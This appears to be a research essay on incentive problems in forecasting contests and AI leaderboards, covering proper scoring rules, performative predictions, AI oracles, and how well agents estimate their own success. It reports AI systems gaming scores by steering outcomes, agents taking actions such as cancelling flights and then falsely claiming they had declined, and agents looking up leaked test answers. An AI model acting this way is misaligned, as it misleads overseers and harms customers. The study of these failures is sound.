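Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss decides. If one reports 71% instead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, because it wins whenever the event happens. The false report worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

The incentive to misreport is even stronger for a forecaster whose rival is bolder. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who reports 90%. By the forecaster's own estimate, an honest report has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster can raise that chance to 80% by reporting anything above 90%, which wins if the event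 happens.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating each other. Each typically does best by exaggerating towards 0% or 100%, so well-calibrated forecasters can appear overconfident. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but leaderboard readers rarely know this.

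People have used such strategies in real contests. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors to win a Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entries most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest forecast had a 15% chance of a top-five place and that his two optimized entries together had a 25% chance. Part of that gain may have come from entering twice.

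Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022* describes a contest with 508 entrants, 71 yes-or-no questions and a log score. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought the others were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he raised his probabilities for outcomes that an invasion would make more likely, such as unusual inflation. He thought he would have done much worse than average without the invasion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, told the organizers that he was being overconfident on purpose. "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well," he wrote.

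This incentive applies mainly to developers, who can adjust a model's probabilities before submitting them or enter whichever of several versions gives the most extreme probabilities. The model itself isn't necessarily trained to rank highly. Turtel and colleagues, for example, used proper scores to train models to improve their expected score, not their rank.

### How much a long test helps

With more questions, large exaggerations become unlikely to win, but small ones can still improve a system's chance of first place. Suppose 100 systems forecast a set of unrelated events, each with a true probability of 70%, and 99 of them honestly report 70% every time. If the last system does the same, it ties with the others and has a 1% chance of first place. If it reports 80% every time, it wins when more than 75% of the events happen. The chance of this is 38% with ten questions, but less than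 1% with 500. If it instead reports 71% on all 500 questions, it wins when more than 70.5% of the events happen, which has about a 40% chance.

This example exaggerates the problem. Real systems' forecasts differ by much more than one percentage point, so such a small change would seldom alter their ranking. The example does show that a longer test shrinks the dishonest adjustment that can improve a system's rank, until the adjustment hardly matters to anyone who uses the forecasts.

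That protection depends on the questions being unrelated. Kupyn's contest had 71 questions, but a single invasion affected several of them, so he could make one large bet across many answers. A leaderboard with hundreds of questions about share prices in the same month has a similar weakness.

A forecaster that is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that such a forecaster can gain by hedging, or moving its forecasts towards those of its rivals. Suppose ten events each have one outcome with a 90% chance. One forecaster knows which outcome that is, and its only rival always reports 50%. By reporting 70% instead of 90%, the better forecaster raises its chance of winning from 96% to 99%, because it can now win despite more surprises, but its expected Brier score worsens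 from 0.09 to 0.13.

Monroe and colleagues proved that in such cases the leader can have a reason to hedge no matter how many events there are, contrary to the common belief that honest forecasting is always best in a long contest. But the gain soon becomes tiny as the number of events grows. With 100 events in this example, hedging raises the chance of winning by less than one in ten million.

They also found that two forecasters of similar skill will report almost honestly if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about who will win. This result probably doesn't extend to a larger group of strong contenders. Each must beat the others' best score, which is likely to include some luck, so each again has a reason to exaggerate.

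Monroe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary contest with enough events still selects the best forecaster with high probability. If they are right, a leaderboard could rank systems correctly even though their published probabilities weren't honest. That would be acceptable to someone choosing which system to buy, but not to someone who wanted to use the forecasts.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

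Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

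1/n + (1/n) × (its own score − the average score of the others),

where the score for an event is 1 minus the squared error. These chances are never negative and always add up to 1.

If two forecasters both report 70%, each has a 50% chance of winning the lottery. If one reports 71% instead, its chance becomes 50.3% if the event happens and 49.3% if it doesn't. If that forecaster believes the probability is 70%, its expected chance is 49.995%, slightly below the 50% it would get by reporting honestly. The lottery works because a forecaster's chance of winning rises in direct proportion to its own score, so the report that maximizes its expected score also maximizes its chance of winning.

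For a contest with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose a separate lottery for each event. The forecaster who wins the most lotteries gets the prize, and the others can also be ranked by their number of wins. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they believe the events are independent. The method requires a bounded score, so the log score would need a floor on the stated probabilities.

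The lotteries add a lot of luck to a leaderboard. With 100 systems and 500 questions, an average system would expect to win five lotteries, and one whose Brier score was 0.10 better than average, a very large lead, would expect to win 5.5. Chance would usually move either number up or down by about two, so the ranking would be almost random, and rerunning the lotteries on the same forecasts would change it.

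According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number of events the lottery method needs grows like n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, while an ordinary contest with honest forecasters needs a number that grows only like log n. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a compromise that achieves log n growth by adding less noise to the choice of winner, but it makes forecasters only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either method.

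Their own proposal compares each forecast with a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted to fit the actual outcomes, and involves no lottery. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens to occur. The Brier score heavily penalizes a forecaster who sensibly said 6%, but comparing that forecast with the combined one, perhaps 4%, results in almost no penalty. On real forecasting data, this method predicted entrants' later performance better than ordinary scoring did.

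Srinivasan and colleagues proved that scoring against the true probabilities would make honesty an equilibrium under broad conditions, but they have no such proof for scoring against the combined forecast. The method could also undervalue a system that has information the others lack. This would be a serious fault in a leaderboard of AI models trained on similar data, which may make the same mistakes.

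For a leaderboard with hundreds of varied questions, a random ranking would do more harm than the small exaggerations it prevents. A simpler improvement is to give systems the same rank when their scores are too close to separate. Developers would then have less reason to distort forecasts to gain a tiny lead.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a popular newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Some readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high, so a forecast of p makes the true probability of a run 0.2 + 0.6p. Only a forecast of 50% is still accurate once people have read it, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25.

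The system can do better by being wrong. Its expected loss for any forecast p is

0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)²,

which is highest at the honest forecast of 50%. If the system says 100%, the run becomes 80% likely and the expected loss falls to 0.20. The system has overstated the danger by 20 percentage points and made the run 30 points more likely than an honest forecast would have. Saying 0% would have earned the same score and made the run only 20% likely, but the Brier score gives the system no reason to prefer that.

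Proper scores can stop rewarding honest forecasts because an honest forecaster has a lower expected loss on events that are nearly certain. This is harmless in ordinary forecasting, but a forecaster who can influence events gains by making them more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They found that every strictly proper rule has situations in which some other forecast has a better expected score than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it is at the edge of the range, such as 0% or 100%.

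Even a forecast with a small influence on the event can score better by being dishonest. If the event's true probability is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast is 30%. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 23%, which gives the event a 29% chance. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues' upper limit on the error of the best-scoring forecast is its distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of its influence. In this example, the error equals that limit, which is 27 points times 0.2, or about 5 points. Because the limit shrinks with influence, a forecaster with little influence has little reason to misreport.

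They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. Forecasts often had a strong effect in these simulations, so the figure doesn't indicate how large such errors would be in practice.

A different scoring rule can only partly solve the problem. If an event has two outcomes and the examiner knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the examiner likes. But these rules penalize errors far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with such a rule might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

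Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between several accurate forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, if the forecaster announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the run would then have exactly that probability. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% are equally good, but depositors would be better off with 10%.

How developers train a system may matter more than which proper rule they use. Suppose the newspaper's system first forecasts 90%, which makes the probability of a run 74%. If its developers retrain it to match the observed frequency, it forecasts 74% next time, and the probability falls to 64%. Repeating this moves the forecast towards the fixed point, 50%. Each round of training treats the outcomes as given, so it never rewards the system for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods have this property.

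*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could return. A system might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A system trained only on past events might behave differently once it could influence new ones. Selection among systems, including through economic competition, could also favour those that happen to steer outcomes. A leaderboard is one such selection process, since developers keep the versions that score well.

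A system that advises on a decision can have influence even if nobody else sees its forecasts. In Hudson's example, a decision-maker must choose between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker chooses the first, and the adviser's expected loss under the log score is 0.69. If the adviser falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56.

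Hudson proposes asking at least two advisers to forecast the outcome of each possible action, then subtracting the others' average score from each adviser's own. Choosing a more predictable action would improve everyone's score, so no adviser gains by steering the choice. The main proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment, so how well this would work with real systems that know different things is uncertain.

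These problems matter little for a public leaderboard of forecasts about next month's temperatures or a swimmer's world record, because publishing those forecasts won't change the result. They matter when a system's forecasts reach many depositors or investors, or when it advises someone with the power to act. An agent that predicts whether it will finish its own task has even more influence over the result, because it also does the task.

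### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to keep a forecaster from influencing the outcome it is scored on. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. On a small, random share of questions, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. On all other questions, the system shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. Because the system can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, it has no reason to manipulate readers.

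Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, but if people saw it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the cases where the forecast stayed hidden. But if it correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 without publicity, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8.

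The method thus accurately predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may differ from what happens once people do. For a warning, this can be more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. A city that learns it will probably flood if nobody acts can strengthen its defences. But the method would give the wrong number to an investor who wants to know next month's share price after everyone has read the forecast.

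Other limits are practical. Software must be able to judge the answer without human help, which rules out vague questions. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if the software hides one answer in 100, the system learns nothing from the other 99.

People also may not put the same question to a second oracle after the software hides the first one's answer, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second's forecast. This rule would be awkward for a leaderboard. Many systems answer the same questions, so the organizers would have to hide every system's forecast.

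The organizers could more simply keep all forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. They could then score every question, and no entrant could improve its score by influencing readers. But this would test only how a system forecasts without an audience. A system that behaved well in the test might still steer outcomes once people could read its forecasts.

### Choosing which questions to answer

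Sempere (2020) points out in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters who can skip questions can improve their average Brier score by answering only easy ones. An honest forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), so someone with an average score of 0.16 is better off skipping every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. These are often the questions people most need help with.

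PPV, one of two entrants who tied for third place in the Astral Codex Ten contest, reported skipping many questions on which he expected to do no better than average. The organizers filled each gap with the answer of Scott Alexander, an organizer and the first person to enter. He scored in the 54th percentile, so anyone who skipped a question received the answer of a roughly average entrant.

The simplest remedy is to require every entrant to answer every question. Sempere also suggests filling in skipped questions with the median forecast of all entrants, so that a forecaster gains only by improving on the crowd. ForecastBench and the AI Weather Quest already restrict skipping. Since AI systems can answer hundreds of questions with little effort, there is little reason to let them choose which ones to answer.

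The timing of outcomes can also affect which questions are scored. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If a leaderboard ranks systems next year using only resolved questions, a developer who cares about that ranking has an incentive to overstate the probability. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that discounting later scores gives one outcome more weight than the other, which makes a strictly proper rule improper. If a forecaster believes the probability is 50% but gives a later loss 80% of the weight of an early one, its best report is about 56%. Organizers can avoid this by scoring all questions with the same deadline together.

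### Entering more than once

A team can do far better with two entries than with one. If a rival honestly reports 70% on a single event, a team that enters both 71% and 69% is certain to win. In the earlier example with 500 questions, a team with one entry at 71% on every question and another at 69% would finish first about 80% of the time. The team needs no information beyond what its rivals have.

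The best evidence that this matters for AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes that is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the site let a few preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the result for the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

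Publishing every result wouldn't fully solve the problem. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a developer can gain by openly entering identical copies of a model. Each copy receives different votes, so each is another chance to score well by luck. The top models are close enough for luck to matter, since the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of their comparisons.

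Identical copies should help less on a forecasting leaderboard, because they face the same questions and outcomes and will usually give similar forecasts. To gain much, a developer has to make its entries differ, like the pair at 71% and 69%. An entry limit works only if the organizers know who is behind each entry. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, describes its proper scores as incentive compatible, meaning they reward honesty. But anyone with an Ethereum address can take part, and one team can create many addresses.

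Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes place a model above one that its developer ranked higher, both receive the lower of their two scores. A lucky copy helps only if the developer had already ranked it higher. They prove that this removes nearly all the benefit of copying in an arena with enough votes.

The same rule would force the team with forecasts of 71% and 69% to choose a favourite. If it named the 71% entry and the event didn't happen, the other entry's success wouldn't count, so the team would win 70% of the time instead of always. It would keep only the advantage of a single exaggerated entry. A forecasting leaderboard could get the same result by ranking only one entry per developer, named before the questions come out. Multiple entries and selective publication are the most urgent weaknesses to fix in a public table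 of AI systems, because companies have already benefited from them and the remedies take little effort.

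## Scoring the confidence of autonomous agents

An autonomous agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, while it works, or after it finishes. If the examiner records whether the task succeeded, they can score each estimate with the Brier score, like any other forecast. An estimate made beforehand helps a customer decide whether to assign the task. One made during the work can help them decide whether to stop it, and one made at the end can help them decide whether someone should check the result.

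Because an agent also does the task it is predicting, it has the same loophole as a chatbot that chooses its own answer. It could fail deliberately, state a 0% chance of success and get a perfect Brier score. As with chatbots, a leaderboard can close this loophole by ranking agents by task success rate minus the Brier score.

### Why tasks are harder to score than answers

A task may take dozens of steps, and a small misjudgment about each step becomes a large one about the whole task. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 36% of its tasks. If it estimated that each step was 99% reliable, it would predict finishing 61%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, and many tasks have several valid routes, so success at single steps is a poor guide to overall success.

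When an action can't be undone, an agent has to estimate its chance of success before acting, even though it has less information then than it would afterward. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and only then estimates a 20% chance of rebooking may be well calibrated, but the customer has already lost the flight.

The Brier score also needs a yes-or-no outcome, but an agent may fix one fault and cause another, or get the right result by breaking a rule. Counting only complete success treats a nearly finished report the same as an empty one. An evaluator can instead ask for the probability of each of several levels of completion and use the ranked probability score, as the weather contest does, but then someone has to define the levels for every task.

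Agent benchmarks are also small. If an agent succeeds on 80% of 26 tasks, evaluators have only about five failures to judge whether it was less confident when it failed. Running each task five times gives 130 outcomes, but they still cover only 26 tasks.

### When an agent should ask

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks. Each failure costs $200, and a human review costs $30 and catches and repairs any failure. If a task has a chance p of success, skipping the review costs 200(1 − p) dollars on average. Review is cheaper when

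200(1 − p) > 30, which means p < 0.85.

The agent should therefore ask for a review whenever its confidence is below 85%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a failure. This is Chow's rule, with a rejection cost of 0.15 in this example.

Now suppose the agent has a 95% chance of success on 60 of the tasks and a 50% chance on the other 40, so it succeeds on 77 on average. The table shows the company's expected costs if it applies the 85% threshold to different stated confidences.

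| Confidence the agent states | Tasks reviewed | Failures missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on the easy tasks, 50% on the hard ones | 40 | 3 | $1,800 |
| 77% on every task | 100 | 0 | $3,000 |
| 99% on the easy tasks, 90% on the hard ones | 0 | 23 | $4,600 |

All three rows have the same task success rate. An agent whose work nobody reviewed would have to succeed on 91% of the tasks to match the $1,800. An agent that states 77% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to review. An agent that states 99% and 90% is overconfident, though a company with good records could correct for that by raising its threshold to 95%.

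The threshold also depends on the share of failures that reviewers catch. If they catch only three in four, a review saves 150(1 − p) dollars, and the threshold falls to 80%. If the damage is irreversible, a review afterwards saves nothing. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), researchers have treated escalation to a person both as a cost comparison like this one and as a stopping problem, in which the agent repeatedly decides whether to continue.

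### Agents' estimates of their own work

Current agents may not estimate their chances well enough for this to work. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The table compares each model's success rate with its estimates. For the last column, they prompted the reviewing copy of the model to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Brier, before the work | Brier, after the work | Brier, after a search for bugs |
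|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

All of these Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always stating 50%. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began about whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

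Seeing the finished repair didn't seem to help either. Discrimination, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model's estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because of uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting, and rose to 82% after it reviewed a tidy but incorrect repair. But with 100 tasks the margins of error are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for the 0.62), so the decline in discrimination could be due to chance.

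Estimates made during the work were no more useful for deciding when to stop an agent. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Stopping an agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended some attempts that were going to succeed.

Searching for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs. Statistically adjusting the ordinary estimates reduced expected calibration error (ECE) much further, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad repairs, which would help distinguish them from good ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

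Instead of asking an agent how confident it is, evaluators can examine the model's internal activity. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used this activity to predict whether three open models would succeed at command-line, database and Python tasks. The predictions were consistently better than ones based on the models' output, and they required no extra prompts or repeated attempts. A public leaderboard couldn't use this method for closed models.

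### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest attempt to score agents on more than success comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
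- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether its confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated ECE, discrimination and the Brier score, and subtracted the ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better on all three. The Brier-based figure alone represents predictability in the overall score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

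The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Under their formula, an agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of its tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, while one that breaks minor rules in 8% gets 0.98. They treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

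Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Calibration looked noticeably better on these 26 than on the full set, because errors in the answer key had made agents look overconfident.

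Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports results averaged over both benchmarks. The table below groups the 15 agents by success rate and converts the figures back to ordinary ECE and Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Agents | Average success rate | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most successful | 77% | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
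| Five least successful | 33% | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Calibration and the Brier score improved greatly as success rates rose, but discrimination improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but an agent that always stated 90% confidence would have ECEs of 0.13, 0.34 and 0.57 at these three success rates, close to the observed pattern. As on Humanity's Last Exam, much of the apparent progress in calibration could therefore come from systems succeeding more often.

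Princeton's *Benchmark* page shows a leading agent on GAIA with a success rate of 68.5%, an ECE of 0.03 and a discrimination of 0.80. With an ECE that low, its average confidence must have been close to its success rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed modest improvements.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that 2024 model a discrimination of 0.41, which is worse than chance, and Princeton's *taubench airline* page gives GPT-5.2 only 0.57. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident results would have been no better than accepting results at random.

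Only three of the 15 agents had a better Brier score than they would have had by always stating their own average success rate. The most successful agent, with a success rate of 80.0%, was not among them. Its discrimination was 0.54, which made its confidence almost useless to a company deciding which tasks to review.

The overall reliability score varied less than the success rate, ranging from 0.69 to 0.87 while success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still common among the violations.

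This score would be a poor headline metric without the success rate beside it. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1. The agent with the 16.7% success rate scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the other agents.

The study covers two benchmarks, uses one software setup for each, and relies on an AI judge for safety. The researchers also had to block several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including online copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answer has good reason to be confident, so leaks can affect calibration as well as success.

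### Training an agent to foresee failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested whether training could improve these estimates. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole task would succeed. In the main experiment, it attempted each household chore six times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home. Training used the Brier score to compare the confidence at every step with the outcome of that attempt, and rewarded steps for both success and accurate confidence relative to the group average.

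Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. One added a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to stop the model from always choosing 0% or 100%. The bonus makes the reward improper. With the weights used, an agent whose actual confidence is 90% gets the highest expected reward by stating 79%, and one whose actual confidence is 6% by stating 19%. That version ended with an ECE of 0.115, about twice that of the two versions that rewarded differences in confidence within the group.

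| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
| Success in the half of tasks with the highest confidence | 36.2% | 34.9% to 36.2% |

Most of the fall in ECE and the Brier score came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara makes the same point and treats the results for the most confident steps as better evidence of discrimination.

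Those results are encouraging but uncertain. The best version's 66% has a 95% interval of 45% to 82%, and the untrained agent's 49% has one of 32% to 68%. Comparing the same tasks before and after training is more precise, and by that comparison three of the four versions showed a gain that chance is unlikely to explain. However, Hathidara trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

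A company that assigned the agent only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have gained nothing from the training, because the untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well after a few moves. The training let the agent make that judgment earlier, raising discrimination at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This could still save money, because handing a task over at the first step wastes less work.

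The trained agent was no better at predicting which of several attempts at the same ALFWorld task would succeed. Its confidence could be used to decide which tasks to hand over, but not when to abandon an attempt. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, one version's discrimination between attempts rose by 0.27 at the first step (interval 0.11 to 0.43), but the gain disappeared over the full episode.

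In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average after training, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before. This simple measure can mislead, because in two of the three environments a formula using only the step number and the length of the output distinguished success from failure better than the trained agent's confidence did. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is a sign of failure. A leaderboard that scored confidence at every step would need to compare steps at the same stage.

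### Benchmarks that credit stopping

The prominent agent benchmarks described earlier mostly give zero to an agent that stops, just as they do to one that fails. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that caution can even lower an agent's score, because checking uses up steps and the agent may reach the limit before it finishes. It also cites a finding that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that does nothing can earn credit when nothing needed to change, whether or not it recognised this.

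Some newer and less prominent benchmarks score the decision to stop. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* describes FeasiGen, which removes a tool that the task requires and measures how often the agent continues anyway, and HopRefusalBench, which tests whether agents halt during multi-step searches. FixedBench tests whether coding agents leave code alone when the bug has already been fixed, and HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for help when instructions are incomplete.

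*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) covers a wider range of reasons to stop. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and banking. In each pair, the agent should act on one task. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The main metric, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

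Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest of the 17 models. On average, the models were correct on 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should stop. Success on one task in a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, so a task success rate wouldn't identify which agents stop when they should.

The agents were no more cautious when an action would change something. When they should have stopped, they declined about 63% of these tasks and 62% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed that it had declined.

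AI systems wrote AgentAbstain's tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged at least 94% of them well designed, so faulty tasks probably don't explain the low scores. AgentAbstain also doesn't require agents to state a probability, so its results can't show whether an agent would apply a different threshold if mistakes did more harm.

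Paired accuracy also does not show how the two leaders differ. Gemini handled 90.5% of tasks correctly when it should act and 65.4% when it should stop, while Claude handled 76.5% and 79.0%. If the two situations were equally common, Claude would be the better choice as long as a wrong action did slightly more harm than a failure to act. If agents should act in nine cases out of ten, which is probably closer to ordinary work, a wrong action would have to do about nine times as much harm for Claude to be the better choice.

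## Would rewarding calibrated uncertainty favour advisory systems?

Suppose an AI company can afford one more project and has to choose between a forecasting assistant and a coding agent. The best-known rankings count right answers and finished tasks, so a better coding agent would bring it more attention. If those rankings graded stated confidence instead, the forecasting assistant might look like the better investment. The argument has four premises:

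1. Developers build towards the headline metric.
2. Calibration metrics reward what advisory systems are for, which is giving people probabilities they can act on.
3. Autonomous agents gain less from these metrics, because their customers pay for finished work and may never see a confidence figure.
4. Buyers would follow the new ranking, so money would move towards advisory systems.

If all four are true, a change in scoring could shift the industry away from agents without any law or agreement between companies.

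The conclusion combines three claims: that calibration metrics help advisory systems, that they hurt autonomous ones, and that they change which kind companies build. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, the metrics could improve both kinds of system.

### How far a metric can steer

Headline metrics influence developers who already compete to make the same kind of product. Entrants in the European weather contest worked to fit their probabilities to its skill score, and developers of other forecasting systems have done similar work. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge too much. A model might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%, which raises the expected Brier score from 0.13 to 0.19. They correct this with Platt scaling, which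 in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a constant. With a constant of 2, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. This never moves a forecast across 50%, so it would not improve the system's place in a ranking by accuracy.

There is much less evidence that a metric can lead companies to switch from one kind of product to another. ForecastBench attracted entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, but large developers have kept promoting agents, and the Artificial Analysis index now gives 60% of its weight to completed tasks. The industry's priorities may affect rankings at least as much as the reverse.

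### Scientist AI

The clearest example of a system designed to give calibrated probabilities is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They warn that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They suggest Scientist AI as a safer alternative that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

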